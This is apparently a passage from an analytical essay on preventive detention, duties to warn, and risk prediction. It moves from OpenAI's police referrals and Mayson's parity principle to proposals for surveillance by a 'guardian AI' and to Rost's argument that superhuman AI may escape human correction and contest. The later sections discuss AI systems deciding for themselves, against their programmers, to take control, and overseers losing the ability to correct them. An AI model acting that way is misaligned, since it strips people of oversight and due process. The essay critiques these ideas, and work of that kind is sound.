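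Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court limited the duty to warn. County officials had released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The court found no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. California law now generally holds therapists liable only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

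That requirement is a serious obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs unless the chats pointed to the school or to particular people. Canadian law may be somewhat more helpful to them. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that a psychiatrist could disclose a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, but it did not rule that he had to.

The best argument for extending *Tarasoff* is that OpenAI already does much of what the ruling requires of therapists. It looks for signs of violence, has trained staff assess them, and can easily report a user. It may also be the only one who knows about the threat. If a company has concluded that a user is too dangerous to keep as a customer, it is hard to see why it should be free not to warn anyone.

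A therapist meets the patient, can ask questions and knows some of his history, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. There is no established professional standard for judging such text. If companies were liable only for threats they had noticed, they would have a reason to look less carefully. If the law required them to search everyone's chats, it would create surveillance on a scale that no therapist could match. American courts might then treat the companies as agents of the government, subject to the constitutional limits on searches.

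Mosk's version of the duty seems the better fit. A company would have to act when its own reviewers had concluded that a user posed a serious threat, but a court would not reconsider every chat they had dismissed. If the plaintiffs' account of the June review is right, OpenAI would have breached even this narrower duty, provided it covered threats against people nobody could yet identify. However, managers could avoid the duty by telling reviewers not to write down their conclusions.

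Canada had no law in April 2026 requiring AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### Missed attacks and mistaken reports

OpenAI might have prevented eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge by reporting one account to police. The harm from reporting too many accounts is much harder to measure, because OpenAI has published no count of mistaken referrals. A lower threshold for reporting will produce more of them, but nobody outside the company can say whether there are ten or a hundred in a quarter.

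In one of OpenAI's own examples, the company told the FBI in 2026 about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the warning to Brazil's justice ministry, and state police arrested him (Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026)). He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo). The replies might show whether he raised the idea himself or was answering a question. The arrest may well have saved the boy, but it does not prove that his father would have attacked him.

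More reporting might also make people less willing to talk about violent thoughts. Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties to warn, and estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have turned dangerous patients away. The figure is uncertain because Edwards could not observe either effect directly, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways. People also may not treat a chatbot like a therapist. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that more warnings always reduce violence.

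Most of the pressure on companies is to report people to the police. Bereaved families can sue a company for failing to make a report, while someone it wrongly reports may never learn who called the police. American law also lets communications providers disclose messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

OpenAI could use its own records to study where the reporting threshold should be. Under the old threshold, it banned some accounts for violence but did not report them. Reviewers thought these users worrying and then left them alone, rather like the *Baxstrom* patients. Researchers could check how many of them later committed a violent crime. Many accounts would be hard to match to a real person, but even a partial count would be better evidence for setting the threshold than one terrible case.

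### What happens after a report

A report to the police leads to restraint only if someone with legal power decides to act, and Canadian law sets a different test for each step.

| Step | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Visit and ask questions | Police | No legal threshold, but the person can refuse to talk |
| Search a home for evidence | A judge or justice, except in emergencies | Reasonable grounds to believe that a search will find evidence of an offence |
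| Arrest | Police, with a court appearance normally within 24 hours | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a serious offence or is about to |
| Take someone to a doctor (British Columbia) | Police, then a doctor | Apparent mental disorder and behaviour likely to endanger someone |
| Impose a peace bond | A judge | Reasonable grounds for another person's fear of harm |

The peace bond is Canada's version of binding over. A judge can order someone to keep the peace for up to a year, with conditions such as giving up guns, without a conviction. A peace bond might have suited a case like Tumbler Ridge better than arrest, since it does not require police to show that an attack is about to happen.

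These checks work only if the police treat the company's report as a lead rather than a finding. An officer who reads that experts at OpenAI have identified a credible threat may be reluctant to do nothing, just as judges were reluctant to overrule psychiatrists. The checks are weakest for emergency commitment, which can begin without a judge's approval and, on the Pittsburgh evidence, may do more harm than good to patients who are borderline cases for commitment.

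Users have little protection at the earlier stage, when a company refers them to the police. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but its published policy describes no way to contest a referral. A hearing before the report would often defeat the report's purpose, because a suspect who knew about it in advance could destroy evidence or bring an attack forward. That concern is much weaker once the police have looked into the report and found nothing.

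## Arguments over whether a prediction can justify restraint

More accurate forecasts would resolve many, but not all, of the complaints about preventive restraint. Some legal theorists think the state wrongs a sane adult by locking him up for something he has not yet chosen to do, even if he would have done it. Others would allow the restraint but disagree about whether he must first have done something wrong, how great the risk must be, and what the state owes him in return.

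### The freedom to choose otherwise

In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse (2011) argues that the state should detain people only for "desert" or "disease". It may punish responsible people who deserve it and confine people whose disorders make them not responsible for their actions. A sane but dangerous man who has served his sentence fits neither ground and must be released. Michael Corrado finds that a similar rule was central to American criminal justice until recently. According to *The Preventive State*, a review of his book in Law & Liberty, the rule allowed the state to control crime by responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it, "regardless of how dangerous they may be".

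One argument against restraining a responsible person because of a prediction is that he can understand the law, weigh the threat of punishment and change his mind, even at the last moment. Officials who confine him on a forecast treat his decision as already made. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) quotes the philosopher R. A. Duff's summary of this liberal tradition, which holds that responsible agents "ought to be left free to determine their own conduct" until they embark on a crime.

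Morse therefore wants proof of a genuine disorder. He calls the commitment of sexually violent predators "blatantly punishment by other means", although *Crane* requires proof that a man has serious difficulty controlling himself. His *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* (2004) describes a gap in the law for dangerous people who are responsible for their actions, which legislatures have tried to fill by confusing moral categories with medical ones. He would leave the gap open, and admits that the public would be somewhat less safe.

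Quarantine is a hard case for the view that respect for autonomy rules out confining responsible people for the safety of others. Thomas Douglas points out in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* that quarantined people are usually as autonomous as anyone else and have done nothing to deserve confinement. The view therefore seems to rule out quarantine too.

Morse's side can reply that an infected traveller is dangerous whatever he decides to do, but this is true of only some diseases. Mary Mallon, a New York cook, carried typhoid without falling ill and was a danger mainly when she cooked for people. Health officials released her in 1910 after she promised to give up cooking. In 1915 they found her cooking in a hospital where typhoid had broken out, and they confined her for the rest of her life. They were predicting what she would choose to do, much as a judge does with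 a defendant.

Few people would say the officials should have let Mallon go back to work, so the autonomy argument probably doesn't justify an absolute ban on preventive confinement. It does explain why confining a responsible person needs a much better reason than ordinary regulation does. Mallon's broken promise may be such a reason.

### Losing the claim to be left free

Alec Walen thinks people can lose some of the protection that autonomy gives them. The state must normally presume that an adult will obey the law, but someone who commits a serious crime can forfeit that presumption for a time. The offender's punishment may then include "the temporary loss of the normal immunity" to long-term preventive detention, as Walen puts it in a passage Mayson quotes. The state would still have to show that the detention was reasonable and necessary.

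This seems to punish him twice for one crime. Walen answers that losing the immunity is part of the punishment he deserves. If so, the crime must be grave enough to deserve it, and a legislature should not add the loss afterwards, as Germany did to M. when it abolished the ten-year limit on his detention. Walen's theory is also hard to reconcile with the indeterminate sentence of the English prisoner Lee, whose minimum term was only nine months.

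Kimberly Kessler Ferzan starts from self-defence. If a man aims a gun at you, he is to blame for the threat, so you may stop him before he fires, even though he might change his mind. Ferzan argues that the state may likewise restrain "culpable aggressors", people who have culpably set out to do harm. But she would require the state to prove beyond reasonable doubt the facts that show they have done so.

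A prosecutor with that much proof could often charge the man with conspiracy or attempt, so it is unclear what Ferzan's power would add. It might allow earlier and milder restraint, which could end as soon as he abandoned the plan. It would require far more proof than the British TPIM, which requires only a reasonable belief.

These theories leave the presumption of innocence mostly intact for people who have never been convicted. Under them, a man who has committed no crime and begun no plan has forfeited nothing, however high his risk score. Walen makes an exception for short detention before trial because "we may ask reasonably small sacrifices of people" for the general welfare. That might justify a weekend in jail, but the average detention of 255 days that Austin found in the federal courts is hard to call a small sacrifice.

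### Prevention in the open

Christopher Slobogin would let the state restrain people who are responsible for their actions openly because of the risk they pose. In a series of works beginning in 2003, he has tried to set limits on this power. The main limit is proportionality, which requires the danger to be "roughly proportionate to the proposed government intervention". A modest risk might justify regular visits to a police station, while confinement would need a much greater one. The state would have to justify the restraint again at regular reviews, with stronger proof of danger the longer it lasted.

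Slobogin also proposes detaining people whom the threat of punishment does not affect, such as a terrorist who is willing to die. This is a clever answer to Morse, because if the state leaves responsible people free on the ground that the law can influence their choices, that reason is much weaker for someone the law cannot influence. But every repeat offender has ignored the threat of punishment at least once, so it is hard to tell whether someone is impossible to deter or just has not been deterred so far.

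Morse accepts that a system based openly on risk would be coherent, but he considers it "politically and practically unacceptable". Minnesota's experience supports his political objection, since one notorious killing led officials there to refer far more men for commitment. A proportionality rule restrains officials only if someone sets the proportions in advance and keeps to them after a murder.

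In *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001), Paul Robinson argues that American legislatures already detain people for dangerousness but disguise it as punishment, for example by requiring very long sentences for repeat offenders. A judge who imposes such a sentence may never have to ask whether the prisoner will still be dangerous at 60. Robinson would limit prison sentences to what the crime deserves and move any further confinement to a separate civil system, where the state would have to justify it openly and review it.

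Germany's two-track system comes close to Robinson's proposal, and the German government argued that having two tracks keeps ordinary sentences short. The proposal is attractive because it pairs civil detention with shorter sentences, but a legislature can easily add the detention without shortening the sentences. Kansas did not have to reduce anyone's prison term to commit sex offenders afterwards.

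Frederick Schauer, in *The Ubiquity of Prevention* (2013), doubts that preventive detention is a special case, since much of the law restricts people because of what they might do. Mayson lists restraining orders, the No-Fly List, sex offender registers, and rules that bar people with convictions from certain jobs. Schauer's argument is a good reply to anyone who calls prevention foreign to the law. But a person refused a taxi licence is still free to live at home, so these examples do little to justify jail.

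In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner start from a presumption that people are harmless, and would let the state override it only in exceptional cases. To hold someone beyond the sentence he deserves, the state should have to show that he has committed a very serious offence, that he still poses a significant risk of serious harm, and that no milder measure would be enough. They also argue that he should be able to challenge the finding and have it reviewed regularly. The conditions of his detention should not be punitive, and he should have a real chance to reduce his risk.

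Most of Ashworth and Zedner's conditions resemble what Germany's constitutional court demanded in 2011. The requirement of a serious past offence is more contentious, because it would have protected someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker from preventive detention if she had no such record. But forecasts about people without a record have the least evidence behind them, and in Alex's German follow-up a serious record was a better predictor than the experts' ratings. The conditions would leave the police with only arrest and other short-term powers against a person with no record who seems about to attack. That division seems reasonable, although it will sometimes fail to prevent an attack.

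### The same risk for everyone

Mayson imagines a state that runs official records through a risk tool at a driving licence office, identifies visitors with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months, and jails them for a short time. Most people would find this outrageous. Yet 16% is the rearrest rate for defendants whom one Florida pretrial tool rates as high risk. If that risk does not justify jailing the visitors, it cannot by itself justify jailing the defendants. The rest of the justification must come from the criminal charge, and Mayson examines several ways it might.

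A charge is often good evidence that someone is dangerous. But the 16% estimate already takes the charge into account, so relying on it again would count it twice.

Constitutional law does not provide a reason to treat people who have been charged differently from people who have not, either. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the state needs probable cause to detain a defendant for long, but it has never held that probable cause is enough. In *Salerno*, it weighed public safety against liberty, and the same reasoning could apply to someone who has not been charged.

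The natural moral reply is that the defendant is probably guilty and so has a weaker claim to liberty. Albert Alschuler suggested something like this, provided that a court first concluded on the best available evidence that the defendant had committed a serious crime. Mayson objects that this treats him as guilty before anyone has proved it. She relies less on the presumption of innocence, which the Court has confined to trials, than on *In re Winship* (1970), where the Court explained that the state should not condemn a person while there is reasonable doubt about his guilt. Fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the national figures she cites led to a conviction, so many defendants would lose some of their liberty for crimes nobody proved.

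Allen and Laudan, who defended preventive detention in articles published in 2010 and 2011, argue that a state that releases a dangerous defendant from custody "bears a direct responsibility" for the harm he causes. Mayson replies with the example of a nurse who leaves quarantine and commits a domestic assault a week later. Nobody would blame the health officials, because they had no right to keep her once she was free of infection. Blaming the state for releasing the defendant likewise assumes that it had a right to keep him, which is the point in dispute.

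The last possibility is that detaining a defendant costs less, because the police have already found and arrested that person. Mayson tests this with ten people who each have a 10% chance of committing an aggravated assault. Detaining ten defendants until trial would cost about $403,000, including a rough value for their lost liberty, and would prevent one assault with an estimated cost of $119,812. If the ten were not already in custody, the state would also have to arrest them, at up to $900 each, which would raise the total to $412,000. The savings from prevented assaults would cover the cost of detention only if each person's risk were at least 33.64% for defendants, or 34.39% for people not already in custody. That difference is far too small for any existing tool to detect.

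Mayson concludes that the state may detain a defendant as dangerous only at a level of risk that would justify detaining anyone else. She calls this the parity principle. Tribe had made the central point in *An Ounce of Detention* (1970), and Marshall's dissent in *Salerno* depends on a similar comparison between a defendant before trial and the same man after an acquittal. Mayson adds convincing answers to each of the likely objections, although she presents the principle as a challenge for others to answer rather than as proved.

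Parity does not determine where the threshold should be. A government could satisfy it by jailing the drivers as well, a danger Mayson acknowledges. She hopes voters will insist on a high threshold once it might apply to them, and she suggests requiring at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. In an early Kentucky evaluation of the PSA, 8.6% of defendants with the violence flag were arrested for a violent offence within six months. It is hard to imagine voters letting the state jail them for an 8.6% risk.

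A state could still choose to detain only people facing charges, because Mayson demands equal limits on its authority over charged and uncharged people, not identical treatment of them. The charge requirement would still limit officials in practice. A charge would be an extra condition for detention, but it would not justify detaining someone at a lower level of risk.

In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) goes further and argues for a nearly universal right to liberty before trial. She bases this right partly on a ban on judges finding facts about the accused before trial. Mayson would let judges consider the strength of the evidence, but only to estimate risk.

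### A month in jail or a serious assault

Tribe warned that officials who set their own threshold for detention will tend to set it too low, because only their mistaken releases become known. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the UVA Law podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7) that judges say they are very sensitive to such mistakes, which can lead to bad press and even the loss of their jobs.

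In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson tried to find a threshold for detention by applying *Salerno*'s balancing test literally. If detention is lawful when the public's interest in safety outweighs the detainee's interest in liberty, it should at least prevent more harm than it causes. They tried to measure both harms with an online survey.

Survey respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, such as a month in jail or a burglary. Those who preferred the month in jail then considered a longer stay. Finally, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents about themselves because they expected people to care less about a stranger in jail, whom they might assume to be guilty of something.

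The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The number of crimes that each detention must prevent on average to break even is the length of the detention divided by the jail time that people consider as bad as the crime.

| Crime prevented | One day in jail | Two weeks | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
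| Burglary | 1 | 14 | 30 |
| Robbery | 0.33 | 4.7 | 10 |
| Serious assault | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1 |

A month's detention to prevent a serious assault therefore prevents as much harm as it causes only if the assault is certain to happen otherwise. For two weeks' detention, the risk of assault must be at least 47%. Shorter detention helps only if the danger is concentrated in that time, as it might be on the night after a quarrel. If the risk is spread evenly over a month, halving the detention also halves the number of assaults it prevents.

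No existing tool comes near these figures. In one evaluation of COMPAS, 2.5% of the defendants in the highest risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Mayson and Stevenson calculate in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* that if each offence were as bad as a serious assault, detention would cause forty times as much harm as it prevented. For the harm prevented to equal the harm caused, the court would have to treat a month of a detainee's life as worth a fortieth of a month of anyone else's.

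Arrests miss many crimes, but that does not justify the policy. If the police caught only one violent offender in five, the true monthly risk would be 12.5%, still only an eighth of the threshold implied by the survey.

People may also be bad at imagining jail, but the nearly one-third of respondents who said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated gave almost the same median answers as everyone else. A similar survey by Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, which differed in some respects from Mayson and Stevenson's, found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison (Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*). Both surveys leave out the effects of crime and jail on families and neighbourhoods.

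A more serious limitation is that Stevenson and Mayson did not ask about murder, rape or domestic violence. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, they thought it meaningless to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, since almost everyone would accept a lifetime. This omission has a large effect on the result. Suppose that being murdered is as bad as 40 years in jail, or 14,600 days. A month's detention would then prevent as much harm as it causes if it averted a murder risk of about 0.2%, or one in 490.

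That is still a very high risk for a single month. For the COMPAS group to reach it, about one violent offence in twelve would have to be a murder, and the real share is surely much lower. But a man who has bought a gun and threatened to kill his former wife could easily exceed it, so "virtually no one" goes too far. The survey is therefore strong evidence against jailing people because of a general risk score, but much weaker evidence against detaining someone who has made a specific threat to kill.

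Weighing the two harms equally also faces a moral objection. If either a dangerous man or his victim must suffer, it seems fairer that the dangerous man should, because he is to blame for the danger. Stevenson and Mayson admit that this is the hardest objection to dismiss, and that in some cases it seems unjust to give full weight to the interests of the person posing a threat. But discounting people's interests is fair only if they really do pose a threat. If forty detentions prevent one violent offence, up to 39 of the people detained have created no danger they could be blamed for.

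### Paying the people whom the state detains

Some theorists would make the public pay for that mistake. Corrado argued in 1996 that compensating people in preventive detention would be "both fair and efficient", and Jeffrey Manns proposed a compensation system for defendants awaiting trial in *Liberty Takings* (2005). The title compares detention to the taking of land for a road, for which the American government must pay the owner. The argument that compensation is fair is much like the German court's idea of a "special sacrifice". If a few people lose their freedom to make everyone else safer, the others should share the cost.

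American courts already credit time in jail before trial against a later prison sentence. Mayson estimates that this could fully offset detention for only about 6% of defendants, since roughly a quarter of criminal cases are felonies and about a quarter of felony defendants go to prison. The credit doesn't help people who are not convicted. She suggests that states might abandon it and pay every pretrial detainee instead, because it encourages people to think of detainees as guilty and already serving their sentences.

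Estimates of the monetary value of lost freedom vary widely. One study of how much defendants would pay for bail valued 90 days of freedom at $1,050, or about $350 a month, with the caveat that many defendants could not have paid more. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, the estimate of $119,812 for an assault implies a payment more than 300 times as large. Part of that estimate is the cost to society, so the victim's share would be lower. The European Court of Human Rights awarded M. €50,000 for more than eight years of unlawful detention, or about €17 a day.

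It is also unclear who should receive the money. A state can pay defendants whom a jury acquits, but no trial can identify the false positives, the people who would not have offended again if released after their sentences. A state that wants to compensate them therefore has to pay everyone it detains, including some who would have gone on to kill, and voters would strongly oppose that. For Morse, presumably, payment would not make the detention right.

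The efficiency argument may be better. Judges currently lose nothing by ordering a needless detention. If the county had to make a payment for each month a person spent in jail, officials would at least have a reason to ask whether the prediction justified the expense.

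## Safeguards a guardian AI would have to match

Mass murder is even harder to weigh against time in jail than the crimes in Stevenson and Mayson's survey. If one person could kill a million others, even a tiny chance that he would try might seem to justify locking him up. Several writers on catastrophic risk have proposed giving an AI, or a state equipped with AI, the power to stop such people before they act. They explain in some detail how the system might find dangerous people, but say little about what anyone stopped by mistake would be owed.

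### Tags, nannies and system operators

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of punishment would not have stopped everyone, because a few people would destroy a city even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million. He argues that to survive such an invention, states would need to be able to intercept anyone who began preparing to use it.

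He illustrates this "preventive policing" with a device whose Orwellian name he chose on purpose, the freedom tag. Everyone wears one around the neck, and it works like this:

1. Cameras and microphones in the tag send out a constant encrypted feed, which AI software classifies in real time.
2. If the software detects suspicious activity, it passes the feed to a human "freedom officer".
3. The officer can ask the wearer to explain himself or to give a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
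4. If the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, police may arrest him.

For the first few minutes, this procedure compares well with much of what courts have accepted. The wearer can answer at once and can avoid arrest by stopping. But Bostrom does not say how sure the officer must be, which court would hear the case afterwards, or how long the police could hold someone. He has software and people monitor the officers for abuse, but this monitoring might not catch an honest mistake about a wearer.

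Bostrom also describes a cruder policy that frightened states might adopt, which is to jail anyone who, based on "some set of unreliable indicators", has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. After the loss of a few great cities, he expects, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He does not say how long they would stay in jail, who would calculate the 1% or how a prisoner could dispute it. In his notes he suggests milder versions, such as barring weak suspects from the necessary equipment, or making only people on a watch list wear tags. He gives no overall verdict on preventive policing, but warns that building such a system for emergencies risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

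In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent AI. The public's main protection is that the machine would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

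That inhibition does little for a man whom the AI wrongly takes for a bomb-maker, because he is a minority of one. If Bostrom is right about public opinion after an attack, it would not stop the AI from jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Goertzel does not mention hearings, proof or appeals for the people restrained. He imagines a critic asking what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw once the machine was running and nobody could undo the mistake, and he answers "Oops." The abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, makes even the time limit optional by allowing for a nanny that would hold back superhuman AI forever.

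Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a "Sysop" (system operator), a superintelligent AI that would act as the operating system of the solar system. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled, but an attempt to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at your house would fail with an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this picture was crude, and *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) recounts that he has since urged a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

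The Sysop has a great advantage over the other proposals because it blocks an act and leaves the person free. It doesn't have to predict the person's character, he can change his mind until the last moment, and a mistaken block prevents one action instead of taking years of his life. However, Yudkowsky did not describe any way to dispute a block. He also thought that the AI, not its programmers, should decide whether to have a Sysop at all, using its own moral reasoning.

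### What the law already requires

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* (2014), which interprets the right to liberty in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is the nearest thing to an international minimum. The Committee considers security detention normally arbitrary if the state does not plan to prosecute. A state that claims an exception must prove that the person poses "a present, direct and imperative threat" and that no other measure would deal with the threat. This burden grows the longer the state holds the person. A state that lets a private body detain people remains responsible and must control that body strictly, so a government could not escape these duties by using a company's AI.

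The Committee defines liberty as freedom from "confinement of the body, not a general freedom of action". The restraints that AI would make easiest to impose, such as blocked purchases and compulsory cameras, would therefore mostly fall outside this right, although other rights, such as privacy, might apply.

The table below combines the Committee's requirements with others from the courts and theorists discussed so far, including the safeguards in *Salerno*.

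| Safeguard | What it is for | What a guardian AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of harms | Stops officials from inventing new dangers | A short public list that only a legislature can extend |
| Conduct that triggers the power | Protects people who merely resemble attackers | A recorded act of preparation, not a profile |
| Stated standard of proof | Divides the risk of error between the person and the public | A minimum probability of harm, and a separate standard for proving the facts behind it |
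| Separate decider | Keeps the predictor from approving its own work | A court with its own access to the evidence and the power to refuse |
| Notice of the case | Lets the person correct mistakes that only he can see | The specific acts alleged, in words he can answer |
| Advocate | Tests evidence that the person may not see | A lawyer with technical help who can rerun the system on altered facts |
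| Least restrictive measure | Avoids needless harm | An estimate of how the person would respond to each possible measure |
| Conditions unlike punishment | Keeps prevention from becoming a sentence without trial | Decent housing, family contact and work for anyone it confines |
| Time limit and fresh review | Ends the restraint when the danger has passed | Automatic expiry unless a court sees new evidence |
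| Appeal | Corrects the first court's mistakes | A higher court whose release order the AI cannot override |
| Compensation | Shares the cost of public safety | Payment from the body that runs the system |
| Public error figures | Shows whether the predictions are any good | Counts of flags, restraints and reversals, checked by outsiders |

Software could meet some of these requirements better than officials have. A program could end a restraint automatically on the tenth day, whereas Kenneth Donaldson's doctors kept him confined for almost fifteen years. It could also pay compensation the same afternoon and keep a record of every flag, including those that came to nothing.

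Publishing the rules for when a guardian AI may act could reveal how to cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In Bostrom's example, the physicist Leo Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep an easy way to build a nuclear bomb secret without telling them what it is. A legislature could ban homemade nuclear explosives without explaining how to build one, but if it also announced that buying certain materials together would trigger the AI's power, it would reveal the ingredients. It could obscure which materials matter by requiring licenses for a much wider range of them, but this would burden many more harmless people.

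Lists of harms also tend to grow. In Australia, post-sentence detention spread from sexual offences to robbery. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that legal doctrine could become "malleable in the hands of AI agents". An AI that interpreted its own list could add new harms without any legislature voting for them. Private companies can also change their thresholds easily, as OpenAI did when it loosened its test for reporting users to the police.

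A guardian AI might be unable to give proper notice, because a forecast based on years of video may have no single reason behind it that anyone could put in a letter. The AI could still write a fluent explanation, but nobody would know whether it described what had caused the AI to flag the person. An advocate could test this by deleting the stated facts from the file and running the system again. If the system still flagged the person, the notice was false or incomplete. A district court faced a simpler version of this problem in a case cited in *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and found that a lack of transparency created an "unacceptable risk" of wrongly depriving people of their due process rights.

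### One attacker in ten million

A guardian AI would also have to search the whole population, while a bail judge sees only people the police have arrested. Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people would attempt a catastrophic attack, a tenth of the number implied by Bostrom's figure of one in a million. Suppose also, generously, that the AI identified all 800. The number of innocent people it flagged would then depend on its false positive rate, the share of harmless people it marked as dangerous.

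| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 million | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 50% |
| 1 in 30 million | 267 | 75% |

A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be extremely good by the standards of existing tools, but would still flag a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Reaching Bostrom's figure of a hundred innocent people per plotter would require a rate of 1 in 100,000. If "clear and convincing evidence" means a 75% chance that the person would attack, the AI could wrongly flag only about 3 people in every 100 million.

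Claims about accuracy can hide all this. A test prompt in *ABench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' values, describes a fictional system that predicts "high-risk potential criminals" with 95% accuracy and asks the model to draft a plan for detaining them. If 95% accuracy meant clearing 95% of harmless people, the system would wrongly flag 400 million of them in this example. A program that never flagged anyone would stop no attacks, but it would classify 99.99999% of people correctly.

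*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues against Bostrom that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, the danger is smaller, but the AI's task is harder because more of the people it flags would be innocent. In a population of 8 billion, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag about 10,000 innocent people per attacker if there were 80 attackers, compared with about 1,000 if there were 800.

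Repeated screening increases the number of harmless people wrongly flagged. If the AI checked everyone daily, and each check had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of flagging a harmless person, it would flag about 3.6% of harmless people, or nearly 290 million, at least once within a year.

An AI could investigate the people it flagged before deciding whether to restrain them. To cut the number of innocent people flagged from 800,000 to 267, a second check would have to clear all but 1 in 3,000 of them. That seems achievable if an inspector visits and looks for a bomb. It is much less plausible if the second check is another program reading the same data, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of the wrongly flagged people are vaccine researchers, thriller writers and others whom any such program would flag. Those 8,000 people would remain flagged however many times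 the programs ran, and only about 9% of the people still flagged would be attackers.

Such a low error rate would also be hard to verify. By a standard rule of thumb, testers would need to run the system on about 90 million harmless people without any false alarms to be 95% confident that its rate was below 1 in 30 million. To check whether its flags were correct, they would have to thoroughly investigate the people it flagged or leave them free, and no government would knowingly leave a suspected mass killer free to test the AI.

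When a million lives are at stake, weighing expected harms could justify jailing people picked at random. On the earlier assumption that being murdered is as bad as 40 years in jail, it would justify jailing a person for 40 years if he had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and Bostrom thinks that at least that share of the population might want to do so. The same weighing underlies the objection that 75% is far too strict a standard for such threats, because a 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, and preventing them may seem worth 99 wrongful imprisonments.

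Almost everyone would reject that result, and a society that acted on it would soon detain everyone. The calculation shows that when the possible harm is large enough, weighing public safety against individual liberty, as *Salerno* does, no longer protects anyone from detention. The limit on detention has to come from something else, such as the rule that the state must prove an act of preparation.

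### When the judge cannot follow the forecast

The safeguards in the table assume that a judge or lawyer can tell when the predictor has made a mistake. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government generally rest on a similar assumption, that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. He examines what happens when this assumption fails by imagining an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited mandate, a formal human override, and authority that people must periodically renew. He also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on malice.

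| Condition of legitimate authority | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it justify itself and penalise failure? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
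| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls four of the failures structural because they come from the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers and would persist however engineers built the system. He also finds that some of the conditions fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, a legislature can still see whether it met its inflation target and replace its governors. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, they would lack the same ability they need to understand its reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions. The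 separate decider, the advocate and the appeal would also depend on that ability, so a law could provide all three and still leave a wrongly restrained man with nobody able to find the mistake.

Goertzel suggests that his proposed "mildly superhuman" AI nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, and compares it to a person supervising a room full of chimps. It is hard to see what it would mean for a human to appeal such a nanny's decisions.

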